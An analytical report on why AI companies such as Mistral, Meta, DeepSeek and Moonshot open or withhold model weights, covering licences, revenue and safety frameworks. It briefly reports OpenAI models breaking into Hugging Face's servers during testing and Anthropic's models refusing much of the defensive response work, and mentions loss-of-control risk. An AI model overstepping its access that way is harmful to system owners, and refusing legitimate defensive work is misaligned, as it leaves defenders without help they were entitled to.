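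Mistral asks all hosts to negotiate, while Moonshot and Alibaba ask only those above a revenue threshold. Mistral's rule includes small European hosts, which one might expect it to favour as a champion of European independence. The rule makes commercial sense because Mistral has started to rent out its own machines, so every other host is now a direct competitor. It lets Mistral give up income from businesses that run the model themselves, sell them support instead, and keep control of hosting.

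The restriction can't apply retroactively to Large 3, whose Apache licence remains in force, so a host that doesn't want to negotiate can still sell access to that model. Mistral marked Large 3 as deprecated on 31 October and now directs customers to Large 4, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025).

### Safety as a reason to wait

Mistral doesn't appear to have given safety as a reason for keeping a model closed permanently. It came closest with the Large 4 preview, when it said that security experts, vetted partners and state authorities would look for dangerous behaviour until it released the weights at the end of October. These testers had a version with fewer restrictions and greater hacking ability than the public one.

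Before the tests finished, Mistral had promised to release the weights, though the tests may still have been thorough. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the planned release date as 27 October and reports that Mistral also wanted the time to continue training. The extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28 to 41 per cent, so Mistral also had a good commercial reason to wait.

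According to Cornelißen, Mistral said that since the preview it had seen signs that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems. Mistral published the weights anyway and promised to strengthen the safeguards over the following months, but later fixes won't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cybersecurity requests, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi K3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 96.6 per cent figure applies to the model as Mistral supplies it, before anyone retrains it.

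Mistral usually argues for openness when it discusses security. Closed models often refuse legitimate defensive work because it looks like an attack. Nolan writes that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but switched to an open model from Z.ai after Anthropic's refused much of the work. The incident shows that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency, but not whether public weights help defenders more than attackers. Mistral has a commercial interest in that question because it sells to defenders.

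## Meta: from open Llama to closed Muse

Meta was the best-funded company to give away its strongest language models. It stopped in April 2026, when it launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Meta has since published weights again, but only for a small model and for a version of Spark that it had already replaced. Its most capable models were still closed on 15 October 2026, the date of its latest open release covered here.

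### Why Meta gave Llama away

In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but copies leaked online within about a week. Meta first allowed commercial use with Llama 2, which it released that July. On 23 July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, and Mark Zuckerberg explained the policy in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

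Zuckerberg's main reason for releasing Llama openly was to avoid depending on a rival's platform. Apple sets the rules for apps on its phones, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* reports his complaint that those rules had held Meta back. He reasoned that if the industry built on open models, no rival could set similar terms for AI. He also thought the field was so competitive that Meta wouldn't lose a lasting advantage by giving away any one model.

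Meta had few sales to lose, either, because selling access to models wasn't its business. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for a closed provider. In the earlier rule, R (the profit from access if a model stays closed) was close to zero, so almost any benefit to the rest of Meta's business justified opening the model. But this argument works only for a company that doesn't sell access to its models. Once Meta started selling access, Zuckerberg's reasoning would count against publishing its best model.

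The Llama licence had one commercial limit. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed Meta's permission to use it, and Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies, such as Apple and Google, had that many users. A startup that passed the limit after the release could keep using the model.

The licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max make fairly small hosts negotiate once their revenue passes $20 million or $50 million, but Meta let such hosts sell Llama without paying. Meta had no API income to lose to them, so it restricted only the very large companies it competed with for users. Still, Entrepreneur notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, said in 2023 that Llama 2 didn't qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it.

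### Llama 4 and the model that never came out

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg predicted that the next year's Llama models would be among the best in the industry. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It also previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta had already used it to help train the smaller models.

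The launch went badly. Critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results. A former Meta AI executive denied this, saying the company would never train a model on the tests used to grade it (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to Llama from users and in independent rankings.

Meta never published Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. If that is right, Meta withheld a flagship for the first time mainly because the model was too weak, not because releasing it would be dangerous or hurt sales.

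Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work. Meta invested about $15 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to Capital Brief, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In mid-July The New York Times reported that Wang and others there had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

On 30 July 2025, about two weeks after that report, Zuckerberg published a second letter, on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He played down the change on a call with investors the same day. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as saying that Meta had "always open sourced some of our models and not open sourced everything".

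He also gave the investors a reason unrelated to safety. Some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them, he said, and publishing those might mainly help competitors. A year earlier he had argued that giving a model away did Meta little harm. Meta had already published Llama 3.1 405B, which was also too large for most people to run.

### The Muse models

All of the Muse models in this table date from 2026.

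| Launched | Model | Weights on 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| By 10 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Open since 15 October |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open since launch |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |

Muse Spark powered the Meta AI assistant, but at first Meta offered its API only to selected partners, in a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than those Meta's rivals sold. Meta said in its launch post that it hoped to open future versions, and Zuckerberg and Wang made similar statements, but none of them named a model or a date.

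Three months later Meta began selling access to its models through the Meta Model API, which it launched with Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented the new model as a significant upgrade for tool use and coding.

On 10 August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay called *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer that day and made a firm promise to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. According to Heath's *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026), Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single home graphics card. Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark, much as Google trained Gemma 3 to imitate a larger model.

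The promise about Spark 1.2 went further than the release of Glimmer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) called Spark 1.2 Meta's most advanced model on the market. If Meta had published it that day, it would have opened its flagship, as Alibaba did the same week.

Meta kept the promise nine weeks later, when it released the weights of Spark 1.2 on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. By then Spark 1.2 was no longer the flagship. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out in early September, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would open the weights. Muse Wonder had followed on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes Wonder and a stronger version, Wonder Full, as the company's most capable models.

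Muse Spark Open is still a large and useful model, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. It accepts a million tokens in a prompt. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two top-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Seven other companies offered it through their own services on the first day. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use the model for free. Some will therefore have to pay or ask permission.

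Meta's current policy thus splits its models by size and age. Anyone can download the small Glimmer and an older Spark, while the newest models are available only from Meta. When Wonder launched, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the weights.

### Meta's rules for dangerous models

Meta has had a written policy for withholding dangerous models since February 2025, before the release of Llama 4. The *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe and judges how much a model would help someone carry them out. It then assigns the model one of three levels of risk.

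| Risk | What the model could do | What Meta undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help with a catastrophic scenario | May release it, with safeguards suited to the kind of release |
| High | Gives significant help, but not enough to make a scenario possible | Does not release it, limits access to a core research team, and tries to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Makes possible a scenario that people could not otherwise carry out, and safeguards cannot prevent this | Stops development, limits access to a few experts, and protects the model from theft |

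The framework counts only harms that people couldn't already cause with other tools, including other AI models. By this marginal-risk standard, a Meta model could drop from high to moderate risk if a rival published an equally capable one.

The risk levels could in principle lead Meta to sell access to a model but withhold its weights, because the same model might count as a moderate risk when hosted and a high risk as a download.

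Meta replaced the framework with *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. The new version adds a third kind of catastrophe, loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, posted the same day, Meta said it would hold models to the same safety standards whether it released them openly, through an API or as closed products.

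Meta doesn't appear to have named any model that it withheld under either version. Outsiders might not learn of one, since a model rated as high would stay with a small team inside the company. The only clear public result for an open Muse model is Meta's report that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release. Meta said the model had extra safety training because its weights would be public.

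In August Zuckerberg gave a new independent committee of Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether the company follows them. Heath calls this a meaningful check but notes that Zuckerberg's special voting shares let him effectively decide who sits on the board. The committee's powers will be hard to judge until it has to stop a release that Zuckerberg wants.

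### How well safety explains the change

The July 2025 letter is the best evidence for a safety motive, because Zuckerberg wrote it eight months before Muse Spark came out and Meta already had a framework to apply. But Muse Spark, which he kept closed, doesn't fit the safety concern well. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, found that it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open-weight models from around the same time, on most benchmarks. If criminals could already download better models, publishing Muse Spark would have added little danger under Meta's own test. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so Muse Spark might have had some unusual dangerous skill, but Meta seems never to have said so.

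Zuckerberg's views in 2026 further weaken the safety explanation. In August he told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discussed. He also rejected the view that powerful models are too dangerous to share. Someone with his views should be especially keen to publish the weights of Muse Wonder.

By wide access, Zuckerberg may mostly mean access to Meta's services, which would reconcile the essay with a closed flagship. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power. Hundreds of millions of people could use Muse Wonder this way while Meta alone decided what it would do, what it would cost and when to withdraw it. That would spread the model's benefits but leave control as centralised as it is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

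Safety is a more plausible reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed than it was for the first Muse Spark. Meta says Wonder is at the frontier, so attackers might not have an equally good open model to use instead. The extra training for Muse Spark Open also suggests that Meta takes more care with weights it can't recall, and may partly explain the nine-week wait. But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep Wonder closed.

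### Weak results, copying and the cost of the overhaul

Llama 4's poor reception better explains why Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI division than why he closed the next model. A company gives up little by releasing a weak model openly, which helps explain why Alibaba opened its flagship in August 2026. Meta was in a worse position that April than Alibaba was in August, but it kept its model closed.

A company also gains less from releasing a weak model openly. Few developers would have built on Muse Spark when they could download something better from DeepSeek or Moonshot. By contrast, SemiAnalysis judged that two versions of Llama 3, including the 405-billion-parameter one, led all open models when they came out. So in April 2026 Meta had little to gain or lose by opening Muse Spark, and it may have wanted to wait until the new team had something worth publishing. Axios reported in August that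 Meta was resuming open releases now that Superintelligence Labs was up and running, which fits a temporary pause. But a pause doesn't explain Wonder, which the same lab finished two months later.

There is less evidence that Meta closed its models because rivals were building on Llama. Rivals did build on it. In January 2025, DeepSeek published two Llama models that it had retrained to imitate its own reasoning model, R1. But DeepSeek's strongest models weren't versions of Llama, and Meta had long encouraged other companies to adapt its work. Zuckerberg's remark to investors in July 2025 shows that he was thinking about whether open releases help competitors, but not that competitors had harmed Meta by using Llama. Muse Spark Open also gives competitors a recent model to study, so any worry about copying seems to apply mainly to Meta's newest model.

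Since training Llama 3.1 405B for about $170 million, Meta has paid for the Scale AI deal and a hiring spree that cost billions, and it is building a data centre in Louisiana that may eventually cost more than $250 billion, according to Griffin and Wagner's *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (2026). They also report that Meta cut 8,000 jobs in 2026 because of its turn towards AI. When Muse Spark launched, The Decoder commented that the spending would eventually have to start paying for itself.

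Meta now has larger AI bills ahead, and its investors are keener to see some income directly from AI. Its advertising can still pay for future training runs, and the money already spent gives it no reason to keep a model closed.

### A new business selling models

Griffin and Wagner write that, after the overhaul, Meta began to prioritise models "that it could keep proprietary and charge users for access". Its actions since April are consistent with this. The company moved from a private preview in April to a paid API in July. When it released Wonder in October, developers could use it through the API or Meta's coding product, Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers could use Wonder Full.

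Prices show which model Meta expects to make money from. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed these prices, in dollars per million tokens, on 13 October.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Muse Wonder | 4.00 | 20.00 |

Meta was the only company selling Wonder, and it charged more than Google later did for Gemini 4 Neon. Wonder's output cost nearly five times as much as Spark 1.3's and almost 17 times as much as Glimmer's. If Meta had published Wonder's weights, the hosts that began offering Muse Spark Open three days later could have offered Wonder too, if the licence allowed it.

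So R is no longer close to zero, and Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer applies to Meta's best model. This is the best explanation for keeping Wonder closed. It fits the first Muse Spark less well, because Meta hardly tried to sell that model for three months. But a company planning a paid service could reasonably have avoided giving away the model it meant to build that service on. Advertising still brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, and the company hasn't published what it earns from the API, so the new business may be small.

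Chinese competition is a more likely reason than regulation for Meta's decision to start publishing weights again in August. Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights two weeks before Zuckerberg's essay, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) described the new policy as a return to what had once set Meta apart from its American rivals. A wish to sell models doesn't explain the decision, and regulation probably doesn't either, because the EU's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover the most powerful ones, as Constantin points out.

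Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and give itself a political argument. Zuckerberg was asking Washington to remove hurdles for American open models, including limits on training data, arguing that the United States shouldn't leave this market to China. A company with a strong open model of its own can make that request more easily, and Muse Spark Open gave Meta one. By the time Meta published it, customers who wanted the company's best model had to pay for Wonder.

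## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai: companies that have released their best weights

In 2026 the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each published the weights of their strongest general model, although none has an advertising business or large cloud business to pay for training. Meta and Alibaba, which are far richer, ended the year selling access to theirs. This is the best evidence against the view that the need to earn money ended open releases, because companies that depend on their models for income should then have been the first to stop. The evidence is weaker because some of the three have started charging for their open releases, and none has yet held a clear lead over the closed American models.

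### What the companies released in 2026

| Model | On sale | Weights public |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April | Same day |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 September | Same day |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 5 November |

DeepSeek (2026) launched V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, alongside a smaller model called V4-Flash. In September it released V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new design, with 552 billion parameters. V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on the company's benchmarks, so DeepSeek (2026) began phasing out V4-Pro and sent its API customers to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready. DeepSeek's list of releases up to 13 November doesn't include V4.1-Pro, so the best model the company sold at that date was one that anyone could download.

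DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets any company host the model without asking permission or paying. It kept that licence for an updated version in October. In the newsletter issue *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) called this notable at a time when other developers' licences were becoming more restrictive.

Moonshot releases a model's weights shortly after it starts selling access to the model. It was the only seller of Kimi K3 for eleven days, and of K3.1 Pro for about as long. K3.1 Pro is the flagship, though its name might suggest a paid tier above an open K3.1. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they had been released.

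K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training and the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Stan's November figures were 67.2 for K3.1 and 59.6 for Opus 5.5, so the gap depends a good deal on how the test is run. In both sets of results, the model Moonshot gave away was competitive with an expensive closed one.

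Moonshot was worried enough about misuse to change K3.1 Pro, but still released its weights. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot measured the effect by having models attack real software vulnerabilities. The released K3.1 Pro succeeded on 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material. K3 had succeeded on only 33.3 per cent, so the removal offset a small part of a large increase. But DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already free to download, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so keeping K3.1 Pro closed would have prevented little additional risk.

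In early August, *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) named Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as one of the leading Chinese open models, alongside Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was also open by late October and tied with V4.1-Flash on Artificial Analysis's index.

In the spring, however, Z.ai launched GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model. MiniMax, another Chinese developer that depends on its models, publishes weights but banned commercial use of one model before relaxing the rule for the next.

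### The case that Chinese companies would close

In April 2026, the ChinaTalk newsletter article *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* predicted that few of these flagships would stay open. Alibaba had just offered two new Qwen models only as hosted services, and Z.ai had announced GLM-5-Turbo. ByteDance's and Kuaishou's leading video models were closed, as were Tencent's and Baidu's flagship language models.

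ChinaTalk's explanation was that teams training models in China "need to make money", whereas American laboratories could lose tens of billions of dollars because investors would cover the losses. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese government praised open source in policy documents but had spent its money on chips and given the laboratories very little. ChinaTalk thought small open models might help a company find customers abroad but would never pay for a giant data centre.

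The article also made two testable predictions. The first was that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the business reality for other companies. The second was that most of the continuing open releases would come from developers somewhat behind the best in China, because a free model attracts attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to buy.

Releases over the next eight months went against the second prediction. DeepSeek released the weights of V4 by the end of April. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3 in July, and in August the model scored above Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the same month. Brand and Lambert note that by 20 October, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, was the highest-ranked open model on the index.

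The shortage of money also eased, at least for DeepSeek, which reportedly raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two funding rounds between June and November. That is less than a quarter of what Son alone has put into OpenAI, by ChinaTalk's figure, but far more than the article led readers to expect.

Lack of money was a poor predictor of which companies would withhold their best weights. Alibaba has a profitable cloud business and had raised new capital in August, yet it withheld Qwen4-Max in November. Moonshot had much less money and opened K3.1 Pro two weeks earlier. The earlier rule in terms of R and G explains this better than ChinaTalk's argument, because it depends on what a company would lose by opening a particular model, and a little-known company may have few sales to lose.

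ChinaTalk was right about the pressure, though. Moonshot tightened its licence, Z.ai raised its prices, and Alibaba did close its flagship. Most of the companies looked for income without giving up open weights, a possibility the article hardly considered.

A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article described the closures as an early blip in a slow, years-long transition to a mix of open and closed models. The reader expected China to keep producing many more open models than the United States, because openness was still the default there. This prediction fits the record well, but it would fit almost any record short of everyone closing or everyone opening, so it isn't much use as a forecast until someone puts numbers on the mix. The claim that the transition will be slow could be proved wrong. If DeepSeek and Moonshot both withheld the weights of their next flagships, a transition meant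 to take years would have happened in a few months.

### Why one open company might be enough

*Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, an AI Proem newsletter article written shortly before V4 came out, gives a reason to doubt that all Chinese companies will ever close their models at the same time. Its author, Shao, who later wrote with Graylin, talked to investors and laboratory staff. They reasoned that two competing companies would both close their models, but with three or more, one can always open its model to deny profits to the rest. As long as one company at the frontier does this, the others can't stay closed for good, because customers have a free alternative.

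The article calls this a prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't explain why two companies should behave differently from three. A simpler model gives the same result by assuming that each company has some chance of preferring to release its best weights. If that chance is 30 per cent and the companies decide independently, the probability that they all keep their best weights closed is 49 per cent for two companies and 34 per cent for three. It falls to 12 per cent for six, and China has at least that many serious developers.

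But these companies don't decide independently. They face the same chip shortage, the same regulators and many of the same investors, so whatever pushes one to withhold its best weights may push the others too. Any company that stays open also needs models good enough to compete with the closed ones. Alibaba showed in November that a company can keep at least one model closed while a strong free alternative exists. The claim that a company can't do this permanently is untested.

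### How the companies pay for open flagships

All of them sell access to their own models. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). That was about a quarter of the revenue Mistral had claimed a few weeks before. Moonshot didn't have enough computing capacity for everyone who wanted the model, and some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in advance to get priority.

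Z.ai responded to a similar shortage by raising its prices. AI Proem reports that Chinese laboratories were favouring customers who would pay full price or sign multi-year contracts. Output from Z.ai's GLM-5.1 still cost about 70 per cent less than output from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Public disclosures suggested that revenue was at least doubling each year at some Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai and MiniMax.

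Estimates of how profitable these sales are vary enormously. Brand and Lambert cite one that DeepSeek, an unusually efficient company, keeps up to 90 per cent of its token revenue after paying the cost of serving the model. This is an upper estimate from a social media post. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money*, which describes the Chinese market in general, finds that developers of open models struggle to sustain any gross profit from the models alone, because cloud companies host the same weights and hold prices down. Neither estimate includes the cost of training.

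DeepSeek's efficiency comes partly from the design of its models. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, while V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one. V4.1-Flash therefore needs roughly a sixth as much computing as V4-Pro to read and a third as much to write. It also needs only a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to cache text it has already processed. The memory saving matters because cached text makes up most of what coding customers pay for, according to AI Proem.

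In October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. Brand and Lambert expect other hosts to adopt it quickly, which will either lower the price of DeepSeek's models or raise the hosts' profits. DeepSeek had already given its competitors the weights and the right to sell them, and it then gave them its cost advantage too. It does not seem to be trying to earn as much as possible from its API.

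Some Chinese customers pay to have a model installed on their own machines, which banks, government bodies and hospitals often want for data security. LeadLeo reports that these projects earn better margins than API sales, though the margins are shrinking. Much of the money goes to the cloud companies and contractors who install the models, and a developer that gives its weights away is not automatically entitled to a share.

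### Moonshot's charge for hosts

Moonshot has gone furthest in earning income from other companies that host its models. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under an MIT licence with one added condition, that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). K3's licence, a year later, required hosts above a $20 million threshold to make a deal with Moonshot. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold, according to the blog Interconnected.

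In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3 but had not yet reached an agreement, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites Reuters. Moonshot already had revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms, and Chinasoft, a Chinese company, had announced one in July without giving the terms, according to Outlook Business.

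A fee like this can change whether opening a flagship model is more profitable than keeping it closed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Moonshot would make a profit of $100 million from K3 if it kept the model closed, but only $50 million, before any fees, if it opened it. If hosts then sold $150 million of access and paid Moonshot 30 per cent, it would recover $45 million of the lost $50 million. It would then come out ahead if opening K3 brought in more than $5 million in other ways. K3's size makes the fee easier to collect, because few customers can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves and most have to rent access from someone.

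However, charging American hosts makes it easier for the US government to shut Moonshot out of the American market. Interconnected explains that the government might struggle in court to stop an American company from downloading free weights, since the law may treat them as information. But a signed contract with a Chinese company is a transaction, which the government has several tools to block.

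### DeepSeek's investors

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reported in June that its first round had raised more than 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion of that and Tencent about 10 billion, according to a Chinese news report on the second round (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*).

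DeepSeek set out to raise 50 billion yuan in that second round and ended up with about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of roughly 615.5 billion ($91 billion), according to media reports collected in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026). DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the amounts, but company records in November showed 31 new investors, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, two state-owned telephone companies, and makers of phones, cars and home appliances. State-owned capital reportedly supplied 27 per cent of the money, which weakens ChinaTalk's claim that the Chinese state wouldn't pay for open models. However, the state-owned investors bought shares in DeepSeek and made no promise to subsidise open weights.

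DeepSeek's investors have very little say over what it publishes. Their money went into partnerships that Liang controls, and only a state AI fund in the first round received votes. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites an estimate that Liang still holds about 67 per cent of the company. Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that the goal was still artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

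DeepSeek can therefore afford to forgo revenue for now. Whether it releases the weights of its next flagship model depends more on Liang's views than on quarterly sales, and the economic rule can't predict his views. DeepSeek is an exception to the commercial explanation, but it is one company with one founder, and its funding comes from investors who presumably hope to profit eventually.

Several of the investors also have businesses that benefit from cheap models, as Meta once did. A phone maker can put DeepSeek's model in its phones, and a telecom company can rent out machines to run it. These investors might accept free weights for longer than a fund that only wants a return on its shares.

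### What openness buys a challenger

Moonshot's original Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so few users that the company released the weights of later generations, according to Interconnected. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that the later models were good and cheap. In July 2026 K3 was on the front page of The New York Times, publicity that an unknown company with a closed model would have had to buy.

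Releasing weights also addresses a trust problem, since many foreign companies won't send confidential files to a service in China. If the weights are open, these companies can run the model themselves or rent it from an American host, and the data stays in the United States. After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face's staff could use a Z.ai model without relying on Z.ai.

In October the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order that barred both DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement, so a supplier can't get around it by downloading the weights. Brand and Lambert point out that nobody knew whether the order also covered models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, as some of Nvidia's are.

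Openness also gives Chinese companies' models access to more computing capacity. American export controls restrict the processors that Chinese companies can buy, but an American host can run a Chinese model on the best processors available. Shao and Graylin argue that Chinese developers turned to open weights largely for this reason, and that doing so shifted much of the cost of serving users onto foreign cloud companies. This is a good explanation for Moonshot, which had to turn subscribers away in July, but it explains less about why a company with spare capacity would keep releasing its weights.

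### How widely people use these models

In July 2026, open-weight models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported in a 30 November headline that weekly use of Chinese models was nine times that of foreign ones and that DeepSeek had set a new record.

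These rankings exaggerate the shift. OpenRouter attracts developers who care about price and want to switch easily between models, and its data leaves out customers who buy directly from a supplier, including users of Google's much busier API. Token counts also understate how much people spend on closed models. The nine-to-one ratio can't be interpreted without knowing whose traffic the newspaper's source counted.

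The rankings do show that developers with a free choice use Chinese open models heavily. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of business requests, leaving 5 per cent for OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, the companies that release their best models could win most of the usage and still struggle to pay for the next model, because the remaining 5 per cent includes the work that customers pay most for.

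### What success could change

Much of the benefit of releasing weights openly shrinks once a company has succeeded. Moonshot no longer needs the publicity it needed in 2024. A company that can afford enough processors no longer needs other hosts to serve its overflow, so each customer they win is a sale it might have made. DeepSeek's 105 billion yuan will buy a lot of processors, if it can get them. That money lets Liang ignore revenue, but it also makes a closed flagship more profitable than it would have been a year ago.

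Success also raises R, the profit from keeping a model closed. Moonshot's licences reflect this. It asked for a credit with K2, and for a share of the revenue with K3, which came much closer to the best closed models. It still published the weights both times. If American hosts refuse to pay, or the US government stops them from paying, keeping the next model closed will look more attractive to Moonshot.

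Shareholders may also affect how open a company is. Z.ai, which kept GLM-5-Turbo closed, and MiniMax, which has the strictest licence, are both listed companies, while DeepSeek, which has the most generous licence, is private. This suggests a link, but Moonshot is also private and charges hosts, and Z.ai still opened GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 despite being listed. Nobody at DeepSeek can overrule Liang to push harder on making money, whereas AI Proem reports that Lin Junyang, the former leader of Alibaba's Qwen, left after a clash with Eddie Wu, who wanted to do so.

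A stock-market listing could weaken that protection. 刘 reports that DeepSeek hired a finance chief from an investment firm in September and, according to market rumours, plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in Shanghai in 2027. Liang had earlier said that DeepSeek was in no hurry to list. He could keep voting control after a listing, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, but Meta's flagship model is no longer open.

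DeepSeek has also set out grounds for withholding weights that are unrelated to revenue. In early December it published stricter conditions for opening models that reach the frontier, then removed the document from its website within a day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

V4.1-Pro should show how much investors have changed DeepSeek's release policy. It will be the company's first new top-tier model since it took outside money, and it may arrive while bankers are preparing the company to go public. If DeepSeek publishes the weights on launch day under the MIT licence, as it did with V4.1-Flash, the policy will have changed very little. If it keeps sales of the model to itself for a few weeks, or charges large hosts a fee, its policy will be similar to Moonshot's current one.

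## Withholding weights for safety: OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's release policy

Safety concerns have delayed some open releases, but no company seems to have named a model whose weights it planned to publish and then permanently withheld because of a safety test. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI delayed most of its GPT-2 language model release, publishing only the smallest version because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

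OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 are the best-documented case since then. As written, DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 goes further, because it describes conditions under which the company would not publish a model's weights at all.

### Three weeks of extra tests

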